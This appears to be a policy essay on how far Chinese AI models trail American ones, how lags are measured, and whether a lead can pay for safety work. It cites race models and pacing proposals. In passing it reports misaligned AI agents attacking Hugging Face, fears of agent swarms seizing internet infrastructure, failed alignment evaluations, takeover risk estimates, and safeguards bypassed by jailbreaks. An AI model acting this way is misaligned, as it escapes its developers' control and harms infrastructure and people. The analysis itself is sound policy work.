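The quotations in the post aren't a fair sample of old forecasts, because its author chose them to make a point. Some are also about China's intentions, which benchmarks can't measure, rather than its capabilities. One writer quoted in the post objected that he had said only that a long US report contained no evidence of a Chinese race towards AGI.

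One participant in the discussion under the post made the opposite mistake, writing that Chinese developers had "obviously caught up". On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model was still eight months behind in December 2025.

Amodei's early 2025 assessment was more careful. He counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company, DeepSeek, that could build models at or near the frontier. He thought others might follow, and that DeepSeek's future depended on how many chips it could get. His count of Chinese companies was out of date by the summer of 2026, when Moonshot and Z.ai had both released models that were ahead of DeepSeek's in some fields. But chips still mattered. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that limited computing power and capital were holding Chinese developers back, and that their best models trailed "by several months or more".

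### What testers cannot see

American companies have several reasons to hold back a finished model. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed an internal alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model does what people intend and stays within its limits. Altman explains the pause in Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese version of an interview with Politico. He says that OpenAI's models can now read his private email and work documents, and that he won't give users a model unless he can be confident it will stay within its permissions.

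Governments can intervene too. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic couldn't offer them again until 1 July. Lutnick told Axios the controls were a one-off.

Most estimates count the lag from the day a model first came out, so delaying an American model's release shortens the measured lag, while withdrawing the model later has little effect. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and 37 days later Moonshot announced K3, which scored slightly lower on the Artificial Analysis index. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back until 1 July, the lag counted from Fable 5 would have been 15 days, less than half as long, with no change in either model.

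Chinese developers can also hold models back, which makes the measured lag longer. The two effects combine as follows:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + American holding time − Chinese holding time

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model five months after the American model it matches. If the American company waited four months to release its finished model and the Chinese company waited one, the models were finished eight months apart. If both waited four months, the models were finished five months apart, the same as the gap between their releases.

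Hardly anyone outside the companies knows how long they hold models before releasing them. *Are Chinese AI models actually catching up?*, an anonymous summary of an analysis by the commentator Nate B Jones, puts American internal models four to six months ahead of released American ones and six to seven months ahead of Chinese models. Subtracting the first gap from the second would put Chinese models at most three months behind released American ones. That fits K3 on the Artificial Analysis index but not on the ECI. The summary gives no evidence for the four to six months. It also compares American internal models with released Chinese ones, which makes the gap look larger than comparing internal models on both sides would.

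Chinese labs' internal models are just as hard for outsiders to judge. In early 2026, people in the industry expected DeepSeek to release a new model around the Spring Festival, but it didn't. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, from the newsletter AI Proem, reports that some insiders said DeepSeek was still working on a breakthrough in efficiency, while others said that rivals had hired away important staff. Until DeepSeek released V4 in April, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had a much better model or was in trouble.

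Moonshot provides a clearer example. In early October, its best public model was still K3. On 23 October it announced K3.1 Pro, which scored 11 points higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot must at least have been training the new model for some time before that, so K3's score understated what the company could already do.

In an interview in early October, Altman says that the lead is hard to express in months, but that OpenAI's best unreleased model is far stronger than any Chinese company's best internal model. He knows how good OpenAI's model is but has to infer how good the Chinese ones are.

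OpenAI was probably ahead. To match its already released GPT-6 Astra on the ECI, a Chinese company would have needed an unreleased model that scored more than 13 points above scaling01's estimate for K3. But there is reason to doubt that OpenAI was "far" ahead, because Moonshot was about to make a large gain with K3.1 Pro, and no outsider had measured it.

American companies probably hold finished models back longer, on average, than Chinese companies do. Several American companies have promised safety tests before release, while Chinese companies that want wide adoption gain from releasing quickly. If American companies do wait longer, the gap between finished models is larger than the gap between released ones, but there is too little evidence to say by how many months.

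### Looking back and looking ahead

"Six months behind" can mean at least three things, even if everyone agrees on the scores. The backward-looking lag is the age of the American model that Chinese developers have just matched. The forward-looking lag is the time until they match today's best American model. Some people mean the time until Chinese developers catch up with whatever American model is best by then.

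Suppose American models reach 150 points on 1 January and 160 points on 1 June. Chinese models reach 150 on 1 June and 160 on 1 April the following year.

| Level | American models reach it | Chinese models reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 points | 1 January | 1 June | 5 months |
| 160 points | 1 June | 1 April, next year | 10 months |

On 1 June the backward-looking lag is five months, because the best Chinese model matches an American one from January. The forward-looking lag is ten months, because the best American model of that day will go unmatched until April. The score gap is ten points in both cases. American models gained those ten points at two a month, but Chinese models gain them at only one a month. The rule of thumb that divides the score gap by the leader's pace gives only the backward-looking lag. The forward-looking lag depends on the follower:

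forward-looking lag ≈ score gap ÷ the follower's future pace

If both countries keep up these speeds, China never catches up. By April, the American models are at 180 points and the gap has doubled to 20. If Chinese models instead sped up to two points a month, both lags would be five months and the gap would stay at ten points.

Testers can measure the backward-looking lag now, but the forward-looking lag is a forecast until a Chinese model catches up, when it becomes the new backward-looking lag. In the example, anyone who measures the gap in April will find that China is ten months behind. So anyone who expects the forward-looking lag to be longer than the backward-looking one is predicting that China's lag, measured in months, will grow. scaling01 made such a forecast in July, estimating that K3 was about five months behind and that Mythos Preview would likely stay unmatched for 11 months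 after its announcement.

News reports sometimes mix up these meanings. Gülen (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*, quotes Hassabis as saying that Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind at this point", which describes the present gap. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports the same interview as suggesting that the gap will close within months rather than years, which is a forecast. In the example, China is five months behind on 1 June and the gap is growing, so Hassabis's statement could be true even if the forecast is false.

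Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Tuquero that he expected a Chinese company to match the best new American model roughly six to 18 months after its release. This fits GPT-4, which took 14 months to match, and GPT-5, which took more than eight. But by Raschka's calculation, K3.1 Pro had apparently passed Anthropic's Fable 5 on general benchmarks by 23 October, four and a half months after Fable 5's release and sooner than Sheehan's range allows. His estimate may still be right for skills such as hacking, in which Chinese models have tended to lag further.

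A company considering a pause needs to know how long its current model would stay ahead, which is the forward-looking lag. But Sacks got his first estimate by counting back to o1, and most published figures are also backward-looking.

### "Months" inside Chinese labs

The author of AI Proem visited Beijing in early 2026 and asked people at AI companies how research could be "a few months" behind. Several described the months as time spent waiting for inputs rather than time spent solving a problem that Americans had already solved. By their account, catching up works roughly like this:

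1. DeepSeek publishes a base model, the product of the first and most expensive stage of training. Other Chinese companies build on it instead of training their own from scratch.
2. An American developer pays a data supplier about $10 million for expert-labelled examples of good answers. The contract stops the supplier from selling the data to anyone else for one to two months.
3. When that period ends, Chinese companies buy part of the same data for $1 million to $2 million.
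4. They use it for post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and use tools, and then test and adjust the result.

In another version, a company distils the American model trained on the data, then buys a smaller set of examples to fill the gaps. People told the author that the aim was to get 80% to 90% of the capability for 10% to 20% of the cost.

If this account is right, the lag is mostly the exclusivity period plus the time needed to buy data and run post-training, and is little evidence of how good Chinese researchers are. Chinese models should then catch up fastest in skills that post-training readily improves, such as using tools, and more slowly where progress depends on a better base model.

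K3's results partly fit that prediction, since it was much stronger at everyday agentic work than at very hard mathematics. The prediction explains its weakness at hacking less well, because Z.ai's GLM-5.3 soon did much better at hacking. This suggests that developers' priorities matter too.

The figures come from off-the-record anecdotes, and the author warns that the simple version leaves out a lot of engineering. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 describes generating large amounts of training data for agentic tasks and then applying reinforcement learning. The company's K2.5 went through continued pretraining on roughly 15 trillion tokens, far more training than a light adjustment of someone else's model would involve. One reader of the newsletter asked why Kimi and GLM models consistently beat DeepSeek's on benchmarks if their makers simply waited for DeepSeek.

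K3 makes the dependence on DeepSeek look even weaker. Moonshot is very unlikely to have made K3 just by post-training DeepSeek's V4, because K3 has far more parameters. Some companies may lag partly because they wait for data and base models, but by mid-2026 at least one of them was training very large models of its own.

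## Does a short lead count against restraint, or for it?

The size of the American lead doesn't settle whether American developers should hold back. People cite both a short lead and a long one as reasons against restraint, but either can also support it.

| | Against restraint | For restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Small gap** | The lead is too short to spend | Neither side can win by rushing, so both gain from limits |
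| **Large gap** | The lead is an advantage that America must not squander | The lead is slack that can pay for caution |

Each argument also depends on a premise about how much a brief lead is worth, how likely developers are to lose control of their AI, or whether China would match American restraint.

### Four arguments from the gap

David Sacks took DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that a short lead counts against restraint. DeepSeek released the model on the day President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. According to Transformer, Sacks said R1 showed that the race was very competitive, and that Trump was right to drop an order that had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same.

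This argument works only if falling behind for a few months does lasting harm. Otherwise, losing a short lead matters little. R1 is poor evidence of such harm, because it showed how quickly a follower can catch up. If American companies fell a few months behind, they might catch up just as quickly, unless the new leader had by then gained something they couldn't copy.

The second argument starts from the premise that America has a large advantage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that America's main task is to avoid squandering its lead. The paper describes a large lead in computing power, but puts American models only "several months" ahead. Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling and distillation, and thinks that doing so could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in model capability. The paper does not argue against safety work.

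Others do use a lead as an argument against safety measures. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was confident that China couldn't take the lead and wanted lighter regulation of AI releases. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down "painful self-sabotage". He sees two ways to win: reaching superintelligence first, or making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thinks China already leads in open-weight models, so he opposes a slowdown both where America is ahead and where it is behind.

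A large lead counts against restraint only if each added month of lead is worth more than the safety that could be gained by using that month for safety work. That is hard to defend, because if a year's lead is enough to protect the country, giving up one month of it does little harm.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, summarises the essay as arguing that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic also warns in its policy paper that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel more pressure to skip safety measures before release, and governments might hesitate to regulate. On this view, export controls lengthen the lead, and developers can use part of it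 to proceed more cautiously.

The slack argument holds only if the risk of losing control is high enough to justify taking time to reduce it, and if developers would use their lead to do so. A lead gives a company time to be cautious, but the company could equally use that time to extend its lead.

One argument for mutual limits assumes that the US and China are nearly level. If neither can get far enough ahead to win, rushing increases the danger to both without giving either a lasting advantage. Transformer cites scientists who want the two countries to identify risks together and build a global system of oversight, but their argument is based on the shared danger and doesn't depend on the gap being small. The parity argument also works only if China reciprocates and each country can verify that the other has done so.

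Anthropic, by contrast, expects safety talks to go best when America has a large lead. Such a lead would give American negotiators more to offer or withhold, but it could also frighten China. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AI with human-level general ability, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

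### How the premises combine

A made-up example shows how much the answer depends on the other premises. Suppose a pause would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 5% to 4%, but raise the chance of China taking the lead from 20% to 30%. Because the pause lowers the first risk by one percentage point and raises the second by ten, it is worthwhile only if losing control is more than ten times as bad as a Chinese lead.

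With a longer American lead, the same pause might add only one percentage point to the chance of China taking the lead. The pause would then be worthwhile if losing control is even slightly the worse outcome. So the gap affects one of the three quantities in the comparison. We can't infer from it how much risk the pause removes or how bad each outcome would be, so two people who agree on the exact lag can still disagree about the pause.

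Amodei says, in a passage Bauschard quotes, that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". If he is right, losing the lead also makes it more likely that someone loses control of AI.

The evidence that American developers are safer than Chinese ones is mixed. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But that test measured resistance to misuse, and a model that refuses malicious requests can still escape its developer's control. American companies have had such failures. In his essay, Amodei treats the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as a warning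 to the whole industry and says milder incidents happened at Anthropic.

### A lead in what?

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he complains that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely say what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. A country also needs minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines to build drones, however well its models score on benchmarks.

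He would count a lead as serious if it changed what one country could do to the other. His example is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems couldn't detect, counter or recover from. Judging a real case would require knowing whether the ability works outside a benchmark, defeats the other side's defences, and will outlast the next model release.

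The best reply is to name such an ability, and Anthropic had named one in a policy paper four months before Bauschard wrote. Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws and chain them into attacks on its own. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Instead, defenders got it first, and with access to the model, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

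This example answers all three of Bauschard's questions. The lead was in building cyberattacks, it separated a model that could do this unaided from models that couldn't, and it lasted about four months, until Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The example doesn't show that four months would have let either country dominate the other. It is also an odd example against restraint, because the benefit came from Anthropic withholding the model from the public while selected partners repaired their software.

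A more general reply is that a lead in AI research could produce leads in everything else. Anthropic argues that more computing power allows more experiments, which yield better methods, and that AI models increasingly help build their successors. A small lead could then grow instead of disappearing with the next release. This seems to me the best reason to think a few months might be decisive.

But the same process makes rushing more dangerous. Amodei's main reason for slowing down is that AI which improves AI could improve faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself, because he fears that advanced AI could escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that it would obey whichever government owned it. America would gain nothing by building such a system first if it couldn't control it.

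### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the trade-off between speed and safety.

1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so precautions cost speed.
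3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team must cut its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays only if s is greater than Δ ÷ e. The leader picks the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the second team:

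leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

A wider lead permits more safety because the second team would have to take greater risks to overtake. The formula measures the lead relative to the distance a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If full precautions would slow a team by six months, a three-month lead counts as 0.5. That lead gives the leader a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster when e = 1, but allows complete safety when e = 0.5.

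Halving enmity thus improves safety as much as doubling the lead. The second team's enmity is the one that matters, because the leader has to worry about how badly its rival wants to stop it. Transformer gives an example of how a leader can make that enmity worse. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance", and a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

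The relevant lead is also the one over the closest rival, which may not be Chinese. On the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 was three points ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3 but only one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was as eager to beat Anthropic as Moonshot was, a longer lead over China would not have added any safety.

The model also gives some support to the argument for mutual limits. At exact parity, the formula gives a safety level of zero, so disaster is certain and both teams get nothing. If they could bind themselves to complete safety, each would have an even chance of winning and an expected result of 1 − e/2, where e is enmity. That is at least 0.5, so both have a reason to sign. If one team leads by 0.5 and enmity is 1, the same agreement would raise the leader's expected result from 0.5 to 1, but the other team would get nothing either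 way. A hostile team that is clearly behind therefore has no reason to sign unless the leader offers something else in return.

Cheating is also easier when two teams are level. If both have promised complete safety, the one that secretly cuts its precautions even slightly is certain to win. As the gap narrows, inspectors would have to catch smaller violations.

Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It treats the race as a single contest with a finish line, which Anthropic's policy paper calls a false impression. It also assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and that safety work always slows a team down, though a more reliable AI system can be a better product.

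### Should testers publish the gap?

The model's most surprising result is that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability µ | Enmity e | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
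|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners, so every kind of race is safer. A race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a small cut in safety will rarely decide it and so gains a team little. A team that knows its rival is just behind or just ahead can see that a small cut would decide the race.

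Companies already know how good their own models are, so published estimates of the gap roughly move the world from the table's fourth column to its fifth. That raises the risk in two of the four cases, lowers it in one and makes no difference in the other. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements require.

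I don't think this is a good reason to stop publishing estimates like Epoch AI's or CAISI's. Developers can test each other's released models themselves, so withholding the estimates would mostly leave legislators and the public uninformed. Developers in the model also have exact knowledge of their rivals, while real beliefs about rivals are often wrong. A company that wrongly believes a rival is close behind may cut its precautions needlessly.

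This could easily have happened in July 2026. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", and that people in Washington were asking how tightly to control access to the best American models. A second estimate, based on the ECI, was less alarming, with K3 probably more than four months behind. Testers can help by giving ranges and separate figures for skills such as hacking. If they published only large gaps, readers would soon assume the gap was small whenever testers published nothing.

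The danger described in the model applies better to unreleased AI systems, whose abilities rivals can't test. A company that announced its internal system was just ahead of a competitor's, or just behind, could give both companies a reason to hurry.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers have written the slack argument into their safety frameworks. When Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

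Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its promise to delay while Anthropic has a "significant lead" applies when Anthropic both has built, or will imminently build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same.

Anthropic ties "highly capable" to the automation of AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice their earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

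The first condition may now hold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

The second condition almost certainly doesn't hold, mainly because of OpenAI rather than Chinese developers. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same ECI score as Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic pulled ahead in November with Fable 5.2, but a lead of a few weeks isn't clear evidence that OpenAI won't soon build a comparable model. The promise would probably not bind Anthropic even if every Chinese developer were two years behind.

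The appendix that contains the promise doesn't give a number of months or say how to measure a lead. Anthropic admits there that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. In July, an American company that wanted to go ahead could have cited K3's short lag on the Artificial Analysis index, and one that wanted to wait could have cited its much longer lag on the ECI. Naming an index, a counting rule and a number of months would make the promise easier to check, but it would also tie the company to a measure that might become outdated.

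OpenAI's clause on adjusting its safeguards applies if a rival releases a less protected system. Such a release is public, so no one has to estimate a lead to apply the clause. A Chinese open-weight model could trigger it, and GLM-5.3 is a plausible candidate because simple methods bypassed its safeguards in most of Anthropic's tests.

Under both clauses, a rival that catches up can weaken the commitment. Anthropic's policy also includes a promise that works more like a mutual limit. If all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match their protection and delay its own models until it does. That promise doesn't depend on who is ahead, but it doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't show that it has contained the risk.

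Developers can also delay a model when no clause requires it. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Six weeks is most of the lead on general benchmarks, where Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have trailed by 52 days in October. It is only about a third of the four months Z.ai took to match Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks.

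## How much time for safety work would a given lead buy?

A six-month lead would give a developer about six extra months for safety work if the follower kept advancing at the leader's usual speed. That is more than enough to test a model before release, which takes weeks. It is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants, and far short of the ten years in the most cautious plans.

### How long a lead lasts

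The arithmetic here is this reference's own. Suppose the leader is L months ahead, counted at its normal speed. It slows to a fraction s of that speed, while the follower moves at speed v, where 1 means the leader's normal speed. The follower then gains v − s months of progress every month, so

months until the follower draws level = L ÷ (v − s)

If v = 1, a six-month lead lasts six months under a full stop (s = 0) and 12 months at half speed (s = 0.5).

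If the leader works at half speed for 12 months, it makes as much progress as it would normally make in six, so it ends up six months behind its original schedule. Stopping completely for six months causes the same delay. During a stop, however, safety researchers have only the same models to study, whereas at half speed they can study stronger models along the way.

A leader that wants to stay ahead can't use up its whole lead. If it keeps three months of a six-month lead in reserve, it can stop development for three months or run at half speed for six. Either option gives it three extra months for safety work.

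The two options are equally good only when v = 1. In general, the extra time is (1 − s) × L ÷ (v − s). The table applies this formula to a six-month lead.

| Follower's speed | Leader's speed | Months until level | Extra months for safety | Extra months with three in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 24 | 12 | 6 |
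| 1.25 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

If the follower is slower, the leader gains more time by slowing down than by stopping. For the Chinese developers, v is plausibly below 1. On the trend lines that scaling01 fitted in July 2026, Moonshot was gaining 13.8 ECI points a year and Anthropic 25, or 18.1 without Mythos Preview, which makes v either 0.55 or 0.76. At 0.55, the formula implies that Moonshot would take almost ten years to catch up with an Anthropic running at half speed. That figure isn't credible, because a small error in v or s changes the answer enormously when the two are close, and a follower that learns from the leader's models would probably slow down too.

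If the leader stops completely, the formula gives the forward-looking lag. On scaling01's separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai, each company would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, nearly nine months after Anthropic announced it. But a leader that stopped at that level and didn't start its safety work until July would have little more than five months left.

### What tests and rules cost

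A US executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models for up to 30 days before release. If a company stopped all other work for those 30 days, it would lose a sixth of a six-month lead. In practice, researchers carry on with the next model, so the company loses less time. scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough safety testing makes them take about a month longer than Chinese companies to release a finished model.

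Some safety work doesn't reduce a developer's lead, because it runs alongside development. METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and Anthropic didn't have to stop development for them.

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to price safety legislation in November 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The bills he had in mind, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mostly require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic abilities. He calculated roughly as follows:

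1. Two nonprofits that do such tests, METR and Apollo Research, have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. A big company might pay $25 million for the same work.
2. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests add a thousandth at most.
3. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% in total.
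4. The next round of demands, outside audits and location checks for chips, might add another 1%.

Alexander puts America's advantage in computing power at ten to one. With training 2% more expensive, it becomes about 9.8 to one.

He also equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, so the cost can be converted into time. If equal multiples of computing power are worth equal amounts of time, 2% is worth three to six days. Astral Codex Ten also considers the case where the estimate is ten times too low and ten such rules accumulate. Training would then cost twice as much, and by the same conversion America would lose between three and a half and seven months, which could decide a close race.

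The conversion looks too generous. A month after Alexander wrote, the best Chinese model was eight months behind on Epoch AI's index, rather than one to two years. If a tenfold advantage is worth eight months, 2% amounts to only about two days, so this error doesn't hurt his argument. A more serious limitation is that his estimate covers only rules that let companies keep working. A rule that stops a company from training or using a model delays the company directly, however much computing power it has.

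### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei wants to slow down by much more than a few days. In his September 2026 essay, he says a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any serious way, so researchers couldn't have learned much from them about controlling AI that can. Today's models do give researchers something to study. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

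He also thinks time is short. He fears that within six to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
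2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says that the United States can coordinate pacing without losing its lead. The first two steps alone can't achieve this for a slowdown of a year or more if China keeps up its speed. On the ECI, Kimi K3 was four to five months behind in July. If American companies lost a year while Chinese developers moved at the normal American pace, China would be ahead well before the year was over. The United States could therefore keep its lead through a year's delay only if that lead were longer or Chinese progress slowed.

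In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic describes how America might get the longer lead. In its favourable scenario, Chinese developers take until 2029 or 2030 to match the models that American companies release in 2028. This would require a crackdown on chip smuggling and distillation, as well as tighter limits on Chinese use of data centres abroad and on sales of chipmaking equipment.

The paper doesn't derive its figure of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, which Alexander's conversion would translate into a lead of 12 to 25 months. But the same conversion overestimated the lead in late 2025. Anthropic would answer that smuggled chips and distillation kept the Chinese developers close and that better enforcement would change this. That is possible but untested, and Anthropic has a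 commercial interest in measures that hold back its competitors.

Six to 12 months from Amodei's September essay is March to September 2027, but according to the paper, America could have the larger lead by 2028. The country may therefore have to use its current lead for the most urgent part of the slowdown.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies would keep to such a plan. He thinks Amodei is sincere but that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and that evaluators inside a company need the force of government behind them, as bank supervisors have. Without it, he expects them to end up like the auditors at Enron. His doubt matters here because a month of lead improves safety only if the company uses it for safety work.

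### What the November proposals would delay

Amodei published a follow-up at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants to slow down, and he proposes five principles for legislation. Three cover risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The other two would pace the frontier and limit how fast AI can build better AI.

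The speed limit is the easiest to express in months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's suggestion of a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, in which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, and he used its model to estimate the effects:

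| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are the middle values of wide ranges. Lifland generously assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. If only American companies observed it and it had the effect he estimates, it would use up about two months of the lead by the time AI automates AI research, and perhaps all of a four-to-five-month lead by the later milestone.

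Lifland gets a very different result for a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the kind Anthropic announced in November. He estimates that it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. In the formula, this means the company still moves at 93% to 95% of its normal speed during the six weeks. He thinks the true delay to dangerous capabilities is somewhat longer than the model's estimate.

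The delay should therefore give Anthropic six more weeks to develop protections for that particular model while hardly reducing its lead over Moonshot. That is worthwhile if the main worry is one model's safeguards, but it does little to address Amodei's worry that AI in general is improving faster than people can learn to control it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's reply to the objection that China will catch up. Amodei argues that America has other ways to restrain China, such as the chip-control bills he supports, and that its advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. The estimates above mostly support him on waiting periods and release tests, but not on precautions that would take a year or two.

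### Plans that budget a lead

A few researchers have stated how much lead their safety plans would need. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by how much political will they require.

| Plan | Time for safety work | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | about 10 years | Strong international cooperation |
| B | 1 to 3 years | A lead secured by the US government |
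| C | 2 to 9 months | The leading company's own lead |

In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power and little support from management. In Plan E, there is even less will to do safety work. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in the best case and 75% in the worst.

Measured lags of three to seven months fall within Plan C's range. Amodei's extra year or two and the lead that Anthropic hopes to have by 2028 both fall within Plan B's. No estimate from late 2026 shows America with a Plan B lead today.

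Under Plan C, a company has less time for safety work than its lead over China would allow, because it also has to be ahead of its American rivals. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were at most weeks apart. A company could use the full Plan C lead over China only if the government made all the American companies slow down together.

The post *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a more detailed version of Plan C, for a company that is one to 12 months ahead. The company would continue until its AI could automate both AI research and safety research, then pause and use most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy. The argument for waiting is that a month of pause achieves more when AI is capable enough to do more of the safety work. The company would keep the rest of its lead for after the pause, when AI takes over the research and needs time to proceed safely.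 With a six-month lead and a one-month reserve, for example, the pause would last five months.

The roadmap describes misaligned AI taking over as "arguably the most likely outcome" of its plan, and recommends the plan only for a company that can't get more time.

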